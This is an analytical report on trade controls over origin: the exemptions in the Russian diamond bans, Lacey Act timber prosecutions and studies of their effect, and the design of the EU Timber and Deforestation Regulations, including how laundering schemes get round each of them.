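When the bans began, dealers and polishers outside Russia already held Russian stones that they had bought legally. In June 2024 the EU exempted any diamond that was outside Russia before the ban for its type and size took effect. The Commission says it doesn't matter where these stones were mined, but importers must prove where they were on the relevant date. Importers must show that rough diamonds from a third country had entered that country by then, or that polished diamonds had been polished there or were already there in polished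 form.

Companies with stock in the EU can have the Antwerp office inspect it before export and issue a separate certificate for old stock, which makes it easier to bring the stones back. This is optional, and other documents are also accepted.

The US exemption originally ran until September 2025 but keeps being extended. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, extended it to 1 September 2027 in *General License No. 104B* (2026). IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* explains that many of the exempt stones belong to Indian polishers and US importers, who might otherwise have had to sell them in a hurry or write them off. The UK's general licence for old stock has no fixed end date. Traders can use it even if they don't know where a stone was mined, provided they can prove it was outside Russia by the cutoff date.

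The exemption is fair to people who broke no rule, but it makes laundering easier. Suppose a polisher held 100 Russian stones in February 2024 and has since sold 60 of them in China. The old invoice still lists all 100, so unless it describes each stone closely, the polisher can use it to cover 60 newly bought Russian stones of similar weight.

IDEX Online estimates that the eligible stock is probably well below 5% of annual world supply. Five per cent would be almost five million carats, so even a much smaller share could hide a valuable trade. Genuine old stock can only shrink, so if customs authorities counted the claims, a steady or rising number would be a warning sign.

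### Differences between the US and the EU

The US and EU bans cover much the same loose stones, but the EU requires more proof. A US importer uploads a one-page certification on its own letterhead, stating either that the stones are not Russian or that they qualify as old stock. Its wording about Russian origin is almost identical to the EU's, but it doesn't mention verification or keeping stones apart. The US also has no counterpart to the Antwerp office that checks rough diamonds. JCK reported that self-certification was weaker than some participants in the G7 talks had wanted.

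US Customs announced that from April 2025 importers would have to declare a diamond's "country of mining" as well as the existing "country of origin", which JCK explains is where the stone was cut and polished. The notice did not say how to fill in the single field for a shipment of stones from several countries. Customs then delayed the requirement, and National Jeweler wrote of "if and when" it would take effect. US importers therefore had to certify that a stone was not Russian, but did not have to declare where it was mined, which would have been more useful.

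The US version is cheaper to comply with, and a false certification can still expose an importer to penalties. But it gives investigators little to follow up. They can check a claim that names a country against that country's production and exports, whereas "not Russia" could mean anywhere else.

The UK's requirements fall in between. It may accept a supplier's signed attestation, but importers must be ready to produce further evidence later. Because of these differences, an exporter with doubtful papers can choose the country that requires the least evidence.

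### Exports, prices and new routes

The ban's cost to Russia is hard to determine. The Commission estimated at the outset that diamonds earned Russia about €4 billion a year, including about €1.5 billion from imports into the EU. The 2025 figure of $2.72 billion is lower, but it measures the value of diamonds mined rather than sales, and the Commission says falling demand has hurt the whole diamond industry. Russia was still the largest producer by weight and value.

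The evidence that Russian exporters have adapted is better. The EU put Alrosa on its sanctions list, and in July 2026 it added another exporter, First Diamond Company. According to *EU’s 21st sanctions package* (2026), by the Ukrainian investigative group StateWatch, former Alrosa employees run this company, which was founded in May 2022, shortly after the US sanctioned Alrosa. It quickly began exporting large volumes, often through intermediary countries. This shows that rerouting happens, but not how many of the stones reached G7 shops.

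Trade also seems to be moving away from Europe. The EU's rough diamond exports fell 26% by value in 2025, or more than $1 billion, according to Kimberley Process data reported by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости in *Стоимость экспорта алмазов странами ЕС снизилась на 26 процентов* (2026). Weak demand could explain much of this drop too.

Russia's deputy finance minister, Alexei Moiseev, predicted that diamonds would cost more in G7 countries than elsewhere because supplies of Russian rough diamonds there are limited (*Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7*, a 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ). This is only a forecast, and he has an interest in discouraging the ban. If limited supply did create a price gap, that would suggest the ban was keeping some Russian stones out, but it would also make smuggling them in more profitable.

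### Objections from Russia, the trade and producers

Moiseev also said he could not imagine how anyone could check every diamond. His ministry argues that the G7's separate system of checks has failed and was never feasible given Russia's share of the market, according to РБК's *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов* (2026). Nobody does check every polished stone, but a ban can still reduce Russia's income if the paperwork and the risk of seizure make buyers demand a discount on Russian stones or avoid them.

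Companies in the trade mostly objected to the timing and the cost. *EU adds key exemptions to Russian diamond sanctions* (Freedman, 2024) noted that De Beers was among those that asked for more time before tracing became compulsory. AWDC said in late 2025 that traders were relieved not to need a digital platform, because larger companies were well advanced but some smaller ones had yet to start. The EU largely gave way on this point, which spared small firms a heavy expense but gave up the link between rough and polished stones that would have made false claims much harder.

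In India the costs fall on an industry that directly employs more than a million people. Its workshops can keep buying Russian rough diamonds for other markets, but they must keep them separate from the stones they sell to G7 buyers. An exemption for Indian polishing would spare them this work but recreate the gap that existed in 2022.

African producers have a different grievance. Their stones are not the target of the ban, but they still have to prove that the stones aren't Russian. Rough diamonds from Botswana bound for the EU must pass the Antwerp check like any others. The EU replies that Russia's war also harms African producers by damaging the reputation of all diamonds. The European Commission's *Botswana to establish export certification point for rough diamonds with G7 collaboration* (2024) announced that Botswana would get its own certification point, so that its rough could be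 certified before leaving the country. This would also start the record closer to the mine. A year later, the Commission's guidance still listed the Antwerp office as the only authority for verifying rough on entry to the EU.

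## The US Lacey Act and illegally logged timber

The Lacey Act excludes timber obtained illegally in any country, whereas the diamond bans exclude stones from one country. A US company that buys flooring from a Chinese factory may therefore have to answer for illegal logging in Russia.

Before 2008 the Act dealt mainly with wildlife. Its rules on plants covered only certain protected species native to the United States and applied only to breaches of US law. Congress removed both limits on 22 May 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *The Lacey Act* gives the two main motives as reducing illegal logging worldwide and increasing the value of US wood exports. The second motive gave American timber companies, which compete with cheap illegal wood, a reason to support a law that environmental campaigners also wanted.

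### What the 2008 amendments require

Only some breaches of foreign law make wood, or a product made from it, illegal under the amended Act. The U.S. Code's *Control of Illegally Taken Fish and Wildlife* (2022) covers breaches of laws against stealing plants, taking them from parks and other protected areas, and taking them without a permit or contrary to its terms. Wood is also illegal if nobody paid the royalties, taxes or felling fees due on it, or if it left the country in breach of an export restriction. A log that a licensed company cut in a permitted area can therefore become illegal when it is exported. Breaking employment law at the logging camp does not make the wood illegal.

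Importers also have to file a declaration giving the scientific name of every species in the shipment, the country of harvest, the quantity and the value. If the species or country is unknown, the importer lists every one it could be. For example, if a factory makes tables from whatever oak is cheapest that month, the declaration could truthfully name three species of oak and three countries, but that would give an inspector very little to check.

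Importers do not have to report the forest, the logging permit or the chain of custody on the form. APHIS, the US Department of Agriculture agency that collects the declarations, says that the 2008 amendments require no other paperwork but that importers should still know their supply chains.

The government has been phasing in the declaration by product type, although the ban has applied since May 2008. The seventh phase added 250 tariff codes on 1 December 2024, according to APHIS (2024). The eighth will cover composites and may be slow to arrive. International Trade Today's *Phase VIII of APHIS Lacey Act Declaration May Take Place in Stages* (2024) reported that APHIS expected to need new rules to define the term. Composites are likely to be the hardest products to declare, because a single board can contain fibre from many trees.

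### Due care, and why no certificate gives immunity

The Act punishes importers who would have known that their wood was illegal if they had taken due care, but its list of definitions does not include due care. Importers have had to work out what it requires largely from prosecutions.

Penalties increase with how much the importer knew, but even an importer that took every sensible precaution can lose the wood, because forfeiture is strict liability, according to a slide presentation by Colbourn. The maximum criminal fine for failing to take due care is $200,000 for a company and $100,000 for an individual. Officials can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, under the U.S. Code's *Penalties and sanctions*. The due-care offence does not cover the declaration, according to guidance from APHIS, so a careless mistake on the form is not a crime.

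Strict liability also means that no certificate gives immunity. If investigators show that the trees came from a national park, the government can seize the timber regardless of its papers. The papers may not even prove due care if there were public warnings about the supplier.

Honest timber importers therefore have less certainty than diamond traders with a valid Kimberley certificate, and may lose a shipment because of something they could not realistically have discovered.

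### Gibson Guitar

The first well-known case concerned Gibson Guitar, which had been warned about ebony from Madagascar. In 2006 Madagascar banned the harvest of ebony and the export of unfinished ebony. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gibson Guitar Corp. Agrees to Resolve Investigation into Lacey Act Violations*, a Gibson employee joined a trip there in June 2008. The organisers told the group that the ban covered fingerboard blanks, the sawn pieces that Gibson used in its guitars. The group also visited the company that exported ebony to Gibson's supplier, and learned that the wood on its premises had been seized and could not be moved.

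The employee told his superiors. Gibson did not investigate, kept ordering, and received four shipments of ebony blanks between October 2008 and September 2009.

In 2012 Gibson and the government reached a deferred prosecution agreement. Gibson paid a $300,000 penalty, gave $50,000 to a conservation foundation, and promised to improve its controls. It also gave up its claim to the seized wood, including Madagascan ebony with an invoice value of $261,844. In return, the government agreed not to charge Gibson over this ebony or over separate allegations about Indian rosewood and ebony, as long as it kept to the terms. No court therefore had to decide how much care the Act required, though the question was fairly easy in this case because Gibson's own employee had already brought the relevant information back to the company.

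### Lumber Liquidators

Lumber Liquidators, a Virginia flooring retailer, bought oak flooring that Chinese factories made with timber from the Russian Far East. Its staff knew that the flooring trade considered wood from that region likely to be illegal, but the company increased its purchases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lumber Liquidators Inc. Sentenced for Illegal Importation of Hardwood* lists warnings the company's own procedures picked up between 2010 and 2013, including suppliers who could not show that the harvest was legal and others who gave false information about their products.

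Some of the Russian oak came with a logging permit that appeared to be in order but had been reused too many times. In 2013 Lumber Liquidators alone imported more than nine times the Mongolian oak that one permit allowed (over 800% above the limit). A factory with one load and a copy of the permit would have seen nothing wrong. The fraud could only be detected by adding up the loads that claimed the same permit, and Lumber Liquidators had bought enough of them to detect it from its own purchases.

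The company also falsely declared Mongolian oak from Russia as "Welsh oak", and merpauh, a hardwood from Myanmar, as mahogany from Indonesia. These lies were about the wood itself, so a laboratory has some chance of catching them, but it cannot detect an overused permit by testing the wood.

Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty and paid $13.15 million in 2016, the largest penalty for timber trafficking under the Act at that time. This included $7.8 million in criminal fines and more than $3.15 million in a civil forfeiture. Even with evidence this strong, the only felony conviction was for importing goods through false statements to customs, while the four counts under the Lacey Act itself were misdemeanours.

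Exposing Lumber Liquidators took more than paperwork checks at the border. Sierra's *Lumber Liquidators Busted for Liquidating Tigers* credits the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning group. EIA staff posed as wood buyers and visited a Chinese supplier that was importing illegally cut oak and selling it to the retailer.

### The Yacu Kallpa

In late September 2015, a cargo ship called the Yacu Kallpa reached Houston with timber from Loreto, in the Peruvian Amazon. US customs stopped about 1,770 tonnes of it based on intelligence from Peru. According to the Associated Press article *AP investigation shows Peru backsliding on illegal logging*, no US port had ever turned away so much lumber on evidence of illegal logging.

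One of the importers was Global Plywood and Lumber Trading, a small Californian company that had bought about 1,135 cubic metres of timber from three Peruvian suppliers. Investigators found that about 92% of it was illegally logged or transported. They could determine this because Peru's forest inspection agency, OSINFOR, visits logging sites after the harvest and publishes its findings on a public website, SIGO.

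The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Corporation Sentenced for Importing Illegally-Sourced Wood from the Amazon* lists three failures of due care that Global Plywood admitted. The company did not obtain or read the harvest permits and transport documents before importing the wood, it did not check SIGO, and it took its suppliers' word without a site visit or any other confirmation. It had known about public reports of fraud in the Peruvian timber trade. The list is probably the most practical account of due care that importers have. It also means that a government raises the standard for every foreign buyer when it publishes its inspection results, because buyers can no longer plead ignorance of them.

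The criminal penalty was small and late. Global Plywood pleaded guilty in 2021, six years after the ship arrived and four years after the company had dissolved. The court ordered it to pay $200,000 to Peru's environment ministry and a fine of $5,000. Forfeiting the wood cost it much more. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *US Company Pleads Guilty to Importing Illegal Timber from Peru* (2021) puts the declared value at $613,182 and says that the company had to pay for the wood's destruction, which led it to close. Forfeiture was also quicker, because prosecutors did not have to prove what the company knew.

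In another case, customs seized 24 pallets of Peruvian timber in Houston in December 2015. The importer, Popp Forest Products, settled, and ICE's *Agreement reached to ensure destruction of timber* reports that the wood was destroyed.

The Peruvian officials who made the Houston seizure possible fared much worse than the importers. The government soon dismissed OSINFOR's chief, on the same day the US ambassador had visited to encourage him, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of the AP investigation. Death threats then forced him to flee to the United States. US prosecutors who need to prove illegal logging in Peru depend on inspectors whom Peruvian politicians can remove.

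### Genuine papers for illegal trees

In Peru's official chain of custody, the authorities issue a Forest Travel Guide that goes with the timber and is meant to ensure that all harvested or transported wood is legal. But the guide cannot show which tree a plank came from, and a logging company with a valid concession can easily get official papers for wood it cuts elsewhere.

This seems to happen often. *Field-Deployable Computer Vision Wood Identification of Peruvian Timbers* cites a finding that more than 68% of the concessions under inspection had unauthorised harvests from protected areas and Indigenous territories. If inspectors mostly went where they suspected trouble, the rate for all concessions would be lower. The same paper cites an estimate that at least 58% of Peru's lumber exports in 2016 were illegal, while the AP investigation quotes a World Bank figure of 80%. In the early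 2000s, studies put the illegal share of the harvest between 15% and 88%. These figures leave little doubt that the problem is large, but they are too rough to show whether it grew or shrank from year to year.

Evidence from Brazil shows how timber documents come to be false. Before logging a plot in the Amazon, a company must estimate how much timber of each species grows there. The authorities use that estimate to set the volume the company may sell, so a company that overstates it is allowed to sell more.

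Suppose a plot has 20 cubic metres of ipê, a valuable hardwood used in construction. The company's forester reports 100, either by adding trees that do not exist or by recording cheaper trees as ipê. If the authorities approve the full amount, the company can cut its own 20 cubic metres and take another 80 from a nearby reserve. All 100 will have genuine papers from a licensed plot. This is the same fraud as the mine that declares more ore than it digs, except that the false number enters the record before anyone cuts a tree.

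*Fake legal logging in the Brazilian Amazon*, a 2018 study by Pedro Brancalion and colleagues, looked for this by comparing the volumes on logging permits with those expected from Brazil's national forest inventory. Mongabay's *Fake logging permits undermine Amazonian conservation, say experts* (2018) reports the researchers' conclusion that people had deliberately inflated the volumes on the permits to make room for illegal timber from other areas.

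A mismatch on one plot proves little, because valuable trees grow unevenly and some plots do have many of them. But honest mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates, and should be unrelated to price. Brancalion told Kugler, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, that the species loggers commonly overestimated were exactly the most valuable ones. The team's field checks also found false paperwork, including deliberately misidentified trees. Together, these findings make fraud by far the best explanation.

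Brancalion said that local authorities lack the staff and technology to check the estimates. Later in the system, Brazil records the movement and storage of native timber in a national database, but people enter the data by hand, which leaves it open to fraud, according to *Traceability of Manilkara huberi Using Stable Isotope Ratio Analysis*. Brazilian government bodies estimate that 30–50% of the country's harvested timber comes from unauthorised or fraudulent sources, according to *Real-Time Wood Chemotyping Using a Low-Cost and Compact Mass Spectrometer*.

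This kind of fraud is hard to prosecute under the Lacey Act. A careful importer of ipê would ask for the harvest permit and the transport record, and both would be genuine. If no inspector had visited the plot, there would be no public finding to check either. The importer would have avoided all three of Global Plywood's failures and still have bought stolen wood. The government could seize the load if it learned of the fraud, but it would struggle to convict anyone in the United States. The threat of prosecution is strongest where a foreign inspector has already checked the logging site and published the findings.

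### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The more visible changes of the past two years have been in who enforces the Act and why. In August 2025 the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security set up a Trade Fraud Task Force to pursue importers who cheat on tariffs. Mondaq's *From Forest to Felony*, a law-firm analysis, describes the participation of the Justice Department's environmental lawyers as a deliberate decision to make the Lacey Act part of customs enforcement.

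Noel and Kelsy Quintana, who ran a Florida company called Horizon Plywood, schemed to import Chinese plywood without paying anti-dumping and countervailing duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that the US considers unfairly cheap or subsidised. They sent containers from China to Malaysia or Sri Lanka, where workers moved the plywood into new containers to hide its origin. In February 2024 a court sentenced the Quintanas to 57 months in prison each and ordered them to forfeit $42.4 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Prison Sentence, Large Penalty for Violations of Customs Laws and Lacey Act*.

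Prosecutors then charged one of Horizon's customers, Boise Cascade, a large, publicly traded wood-products company that had bought more than $30 million of hardwood plywood from Horizon between 2018 and 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Boise Cascade Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced for Violating the Lacey Act* says that the company either knew Horizon was importing the wood illegally or was wilfully blind to it. Federal agents searched Horizon's warehouse in January 2021, and Boise Cascade, which knew about the search, placed at least ten new orders in the following two weeks. In April 2026 it pleaded guilty to a felony, received five years' probation and paid a fine of $6.382 million, twice its gross profit from the illegal wood.

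Boise Cascade did not import the plywood, so the case is a recent and expensive precedent for any company that buys from an importer and ignores obvious warnings. However, the case had little to do with forests. The plywood was illegal because Horizon had smuggled it and filed false declarations, and the Justice Department did not say that anyone had cut the trees illegally.

Smaller cases follow the same pattern. An importer of cabinets and vanities misstated the species of its Chinese wood, declared that it came from Malaysia, and had to pay $360,000 in fines, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *False Import Declaration Yields $1 Million in Fines and Duties*. In September 2026, customs officers in Baltimore announced that they had seized more than 8,500 sheets of plywood shipped secretly from China under a stolen identity, according to CBS News' *CBP seizes $142K in plywood allegedly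 imported using stolen identity* (2026).

The government presents this as a stronger campaign against illegal logging. In an April 2026 speech, *Principal Deputy Attorney General Adam Gustafson of ENRD Gives Remarks*, Gustafson announced two new posts for intelligence analysts who will work on timber and other trafficking, and training for investigators in Indonesia, Vietnam and India. The training could help with the Act's main weakness, which is the difficulty of getting evidence from the forest. He also said a competitor's complaint had started the Quintana investigation.

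That detail may explain the change of emphasis. A US plywood maker that loses sales to a rival has reason to report that rival, and the Treasury gains when importers pay their duties. Nobody in the United States has a comparable financial interest in reporting an inflated tree count in Brazil, so the government still relies on campaigners for much of that work. Both kinds of case punish false claims about origin, and some of the wood disguised to avoid tariffs may also be illegally cut. But the number of convictions is a poor guide to how much illegal logging the Act prevents.

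### How much illegal wood did the Act keep out?

Researchers cannot count illegal imports directly, because successful smugglers do not report them. Three studies have tried to estimate the effect in other ways.

*The impacts of the Lacey Act Amendment of 2008* (Prestemon 2015) examined monthly US import prices and quantities up to June 2013, starting in 1989 for tropical lumber and in 1996 for hardwood plywood. The prices are essential because the amendments took effect as the US housing market was collapsing, and either event could reduce imports. Weaker demand from builders would also lower prices, whereas a law that removed some of the supply would raise them.

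Prestemon found the second pattern. After the 2008 amendments, prices of tropical lumber from Bolivia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Peru rose by double-digit percentages, and quantities fell by double-digit percentages. The percentage fall in quantities was generally about twice the rise in prices. Prices and quantities of plywood from Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia changed by similar amounts. The changes for plywood from China, Ecuador and Taiwan were smaller, and some were too small to distinguish from chance.

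This is good evidence that the Act made risky wood scarcer in the United States. It does not show how much of the wood no longer imported was illegal, since importers may also stop buying legal timber from a country with a bad reputation. The weak result for China is also a problem, because Chinese factories were thought to supply most of the illegal wood that reached the US.

The second study is *The Lacey Act's Effectiveness in Reducing Illegal Wood Imports*, which the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published in 2015. The consultant Sam Lawson wrote it and tried to estimate the volume of illegal imports itself. For each source country, he multiplied the volume of US imports by an estimate of the share that was illegal. For China, he first modelled where its factories bought their logs. He then compared the estimates for 2007 and 2013.

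On this basis illegal imports fell by 32%. The figure rises to 44% if one assumes that US buyers of wood from China, Indonesia and Vietnam also became pickier and chose a cleaner selection than other customers. Even with that assumption, about 4.7 million cubic metres of illegal wood, worth around $2.8 billion, still reached the US in 2013. (The volume counts the logs needed to make each product.)

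| Source | All US wood imports, 2007–2013 | Estimated illegal imports | Estimated illegal imports, assuming pickier buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Hong Kong | +3% | −32% | −46% |
| Indonesia | −17% | −33% | −59% |
| Malaysia | −33% | −68% | −68% |
| Congo Basin | 0% | −25% | −25% |
| Vietnam | +118% | +100% | +95% |
| Total | +3% | −32% | −44% |

The Act caused only part of this fall. China accounts for about 60% of it, mainly because the share of its log and lumber imports from high-risk countries dropped from over 80% to 45%. Lawson thinks other causes probably mattered more than American buyers. Gabon banned log exports, Russia raised its export tariffs, and the best trees in many places were running out. Only about 9% of China's wood supply ended up in the United States, which is enough to matter to Chinese factories but hardly enough to change the whole industry.

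The clearest sign of American influence is that US imports of tropical plywood from China fell by almost 90%, while imports of other Chinese plywood stayed roughly level. Changes in tariffs cannot explain the difference. But the remaining plywood may still have included illegally logged wood, because much of the hardwood that Chinese mills use comes from the Russian Far East, where illegal logging is also common. Buyers seem to have avoided the wood that the public associates with deforestation, without checking the rest much more carefully.

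Lawson also found mixed results in individual trades. The estimated share of Indonesian paper that came from illegally cleared natural forest fell from 34% to 2%, partly because the largest producer changed its practices. US imports of lumber from Peru fell by more than 70% between 2007 and 2010 and remained less than half their earlier peak. But he found little sign that the Act had affected lumber from the Congo Basin or plywood from Malaysia. Overall, the share of US wood imports that came from high-risk countries rose from 19% to 27%, partly because the housing slump mostly hit safer suppliers such as Canada.

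Lawson criticises Prestemon's study for leaving out possible causes such as changes in wood technology and for treating Canadian hardwood as a fair comparison with tropical hardwood. But his own 32% figure depends on rough estimates of how much wood is illegal in each country, and the extra 12 points depend on an assumption about how buyers behave. Prestemon's price data are much firmer but address a narrower question.

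The third study, *The long-term effects of the Lacey Act Amendment on high-risk timber species* (2025), covers a much longer period. It examines US imports of two groups of tropical hardwoods, keruing and meranti, from Indonesia and Malaysia between 1990 and 2023. Each trade name covers multiple species, which makes the trade harder to monitor. The study models import volumes and prices over time and tests whether they shifted when the amendments took effect in May 2008. The hypothesis was that volumes would fall and prices would rise. The results were broadly as expected, but the effects were complex and changed over the years.

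The long period shows that the market did not return to normal after the first few prosecutions, but it also makes the cause harder to identify. The financial crisis began in the same year as the amendments, and much else changed in Asian forests and timber markets over the next 15 years.

Together, the studies make it likely that the Act reduced US imports of the most obviously risky timber, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. The effect was probably weakest for furniture and flooring processed in a third country. Those goods made up much of the remaining illegal wood.

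### Did the trees stay in the forest?

A US ban can reduce illegal logging only if the loggers cannot easily sell to someone else. In 2015 they had a very large alternative market in China, which ChinaFile's *China, Both Major Cause of and Potential Solution to Illegal Logging* (2015) describes as the world's largest importer and consumer of wood products. China's imports more than tripled between 2000 and 2013, to 94 million cubic metres, mainly because of domestic demand.

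A Chinese factory could therefore obey US law while buying as much illegal wood from Russia as before. If it buys equal amounts of legal and illegal oak and sells a tenth of its flooring to Americans, it can make all the American flooring from legal oak and use the illegal oak in flooring it sells elsewhere.

The trade data do not show a surge of high-risk timber into China after 2008. According to Lawson's study, China's imports from Russia grew by only 4% between 2008 and 2013, while its total wood imports grew by almost 20%. Imports from Latin America and Malaysia fell. This is evidence against the idea that China absorbed whatever timber Americans refused, but the data do not show how factories divided up the illegal wood they did buy.

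Vietnam is a more worrying case. Its imports of logs and lumber from Laos tripled between 2007 and 2012, while US imports of Vietnamese wood products more than doubled. American buyers who would have been wary of Lao timber may well have bought some of it as Vietnamese furniture. The EIA has reported persistent trafficking of illegal timber from both Laos and Cambodia into Vietnam, according to Eco-Business' *Illegal timber from Cambodia and Laos bypasses Vietnam safeguards*.

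Peru is the best place to see what happened in the forest, because the US cut its purchases there so sharply. Other countries also bought less Peruvian lumber, at least up to 2013, so they did not replace American buyers. Yet official data cited in the study of Peruvian timbers show that the volume of wood from illegally logged trees rose from 1.15 million to 1.8 million cubic metres a year over about a decade. The trade and logging data do not cover exactly the same period, and better inspections might explain some of the rise. Even so, there is no sign that loggers cut fewer trees because Americans bought less. Peruvians may have bought much of the wood themselves, and foreign import laws do not cover wood that is never exported.

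When a rich market closes, illegal loggers may have to accept a lower price, and some trees are then not worth cutting. Their losses grow as more countries close their markets. Australia, Japan, the UK and the EU have all passed timber laws since 2008, which makes it harder to divert illegal timber to other markets than it was when the United States acted alone.

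## The EU's timber and deforestation regulations

The EU adopted its Timber Regulation in 2010, two years after Congress widened the Lacey Act. The regulation bans illegally harvested wood and requires the company that first places wood on the EU market to investigate its origin beforehand. An authority can therefore penalise an importer that made no proper enquiries, without having to prove that the wood was illegally harvested.

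On 30 December 2026 the EU will begin to replace this law with the Deforestation Regulation, which covers six farm commodities as well as wood. Importers will have to report the exact land their goods came from, which neither the Lacey Act nor the diamond rules require. Nobody has enforced the new law yet, so only its design can be judged.

### The Timber Regulation and government licences

The Timber Regulation let each member state decide how many importers to inspect and how heavily to fine violators, so a careless importer's risk of a heavy fine could depend on the country where it did business.

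Companies also disagreed with authorities about who had to investigate. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this question in November 2025, in case C-117/24. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), a law-firm analysis, the court held that a subsidiary does not comply merely by pointing to its parent company's management system. A subsidiary that imports wood must exercise due diligence itself. The European Commission takes the same view of the Deforestation Regulation.

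The EU also accepts some government certificates for timber. Under an agreement with the EU, Indonesia issues Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT) licences. Like a Kimberley certificate, a licence lets the exporting government vouch for the goods. Under the new law, a valid licence will still count as proof that wood is legal, but not that it is deforestation-free. If Indonesia lawfully allows a company to turn a forest into an oil palm plantation, timber from the felled trees may be legal but still banned in the EU.

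The old regulation will continue to apply until the end of 2029 to timber produced before 29 June 2023, the day the Deforestation Regulation entered into force. This creates the same loophole as the exemption for old Russian diamonds, because a plank seldom shows when the tree was felled, and an importer without coordinates has a reason to claim that its wood is older than it is.

### What the Deforestation Regulation bans

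The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2024) covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, along with many products made from them. Companies may sell these goods in the EU, or export them from it, only if the goods are deforestation-free, were produced in compliance with the producing country's laws, and are covered by a due diligence statement.

The EU's deforestation regulation defines deforestation as the conversion of forest to farmland, and it bans goods produced on land deforested after 31 December 2020. Coffee from a farm that replaced forest in 2021 is permanently banned, even if the farmer had a permit, but a farm that replaced forest in 2019 passes. The ban applies even if a wildfire destroyed the forest and a farmer later planted cocoa there. Clearing forest for a mine or a road doesn't count as deforestation, because neither is farming. Wood must also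 pass a further test, which mainly rules out logging that replaces natural forest with planted trees.

The deforestation regulation defines a forest as an area of more than half a hectare with trees over five metres tall and a canopy that covers more than 10% of the ground. The definition excludes plantations of crops such as oil palm, so replacing old palms with new ones does not count as deforestation.

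The fixed date makes the deforestation test relatively easy to check. An official only has to determine whether there was forest on the land at the end of 2020 and whether there is a farm on it now, without interpreting a foreign permit or deciding whether someone obtained it corruptly.

The second condition is harder to check. It covers the laws that apply in the area of production, including laws on land rights, the environment, taxes and corruption. It also covers labour law, which the Lacey Act does not. Few importers could examine all of this for every farm. According to Hogan Lovells, the Commission advised in May 2026 that importers may start with public information, such as the World Bank's governance indicators, and collect detailed documents mainly for riskier supply chains.

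### One consignment of coffee

Suppose a cooperative sells 18 tonnes of coffee beans to an importer in Hamburg. The beans come from 30 one-hectare farms in a district where a hectare yields about 0.6 tonnes.

The importer first has to obtain the latitude and longitude of every farm to six decimal places, a precision of about 11 centimetres. A single point is enough for a plot of up to four hectares, but a larger plot requires a polygon, a series of points tracing its boundary. The importer must also record the quantity, the period of production, the supplier's details and evidence that the coffee is legal.

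The importer then assesses the risk that the coffee breaks the rules. Besides the danger of mixing, the criteria include the complexity of the supply chain and corruption and forged documents in the country of production. A certificate from a private scheme can count as evidence, but it does not replace the importer's own assessment. Unless the risk is negligible, the importer must reduce it before selling the coffee, for example by commissioning an independent audit.

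Once satisfied, the importer files its due diligence statement in an EU database and thereby takes responsibility for the coffee. The database issues a reference number, which the importer gives to customs. The importer must keep its evidence for five years.

Customs officers will not initially have a direct link to that database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), the amendment adopted in December 2025, moved the deadline for the link from June 2028 to December 2029. Until then, customs and the authorities that enforce the deforestation regulation have to exchange warnings by other means. Even with the link, a release by customs will not prove that goods comply.

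The regulation bars mass balance, so the beans must stay separate from coffee of unknown or forbidden origin at every step from the farms to the EU market, according to the Commission guidance quoted in Fairtrade's *EUDR FAQ* (2026).

Instant coffee offers a way around these rules for one more year, because it joins the list of covered products only on 30 December 2027. Until then, a factory outside the EU can make instant coffee from beans grown on newly cleared land and legally sell it in the EU, much as a workshop in Surat could once cut Russian rough diamonds into stones that counted as Indian.

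### What an inspector can see from space

An inspector who has the coordinates can compare satellite images from late 2020 with recent ones. If the earlier image shows forest and the later one shows coffee, the regulation bars everything from that plot. The inspector can make this comparison from Hamburg without the producing country's help, whereas field audits abroad need that country's consent. Peru's government, which could dismiss the head of its forest inspectorate, could not have removed images from a European archive.

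Small plots are harder to check. A square plot of four hectares has sides of 200 metres, so an inspector given only a single point at its centre cannot tell whether a clearing 90 metres away belongs to the farm. Lawmakers have told the Commission to reconsider the four-hectare threshold by 2030. Coffee grown under shade trees is also difficult to check, because the regulation treats the land as farmland but it may look much like forest from above.

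These problems concern the plot, and better maps and images could reduce them. But even a perfect image of the plot cannot show that a particular batch of coffee grew there.

Suppose ten of the cooperative's 30 farms sell their harvest to a local roaster. The cooperative replaces the missing six tonnes with beans from ten other farms, whose owners cleared forest in 2022, and gives the importer the coordinates of the original 30. All the coordinates are genuine, and every plot passes the satellite check. Thirty hectares could easily have produced 18 tonnes, so the yield looks normal too.

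Coordinates do limit the size of such a fraud. If the cooperative listed only the 20 farms that actually supplied it, 18 tonnes would imply a yield of 0.9 tonnes per hectare, 50% above the district average, and a careful inspector might notice. To launder coffee safely, the cooperative needs the locations of clean farms whose harvest went elsewhere. Many such farms will exist wherever much of the crop goes to local or non-European buyers, because those sales never enter the EU database.

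The database could help detect cruder frauds like Lumber Liquidators' overused logging permit, such as importers in several countries all claiming the same few farms. But the regulation requires importers to report the total quantity and a list of plots, not how much each plot supplied. The rules for silos also make importers list plots whose crop may not be in the shipment, so the same plot can legitimately appear in many statements.

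Satellite images can sometimes expose a lie about where timber came from. Suppose a mill in a third country makes plywood from its own birch and from Russian birch, which the EU banned after Russia invaded Ukraine. The mill declares that all the wood came from a local forest where loggers felled every tree. If images show that forest still standing, the claim is false. If the mill names a forest that loggers did clear, the inspector would have to estimate how much wood it held. Images are much less useful where loggers take only a few valuable trees per hectare, as with ipê in Brazil, and the coordinates of a licensed plot would look correct even if its tree count were inflated.

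The European Union lets authorities use satellite data to determine whether goods are deforestation-free. Another provision lets them use anatomical, chemical or DNA tests to determine where the goods were produced, so the drafters seem to have recognised that these are separate questions.

A landowner can also exploit the definition of a plot, which may cover only part of a property. A farmer who clears forest beside an old coffee field can declare only the old field and mix the two harvests. The rule for cattle is stricter in one respect, because importers must give the location of every establishment where the animals lived. Without this requirement, a rancher could raise calves on newly cleared land and declare only the older ranch where they were fattened.

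### Country risk and inspection rates

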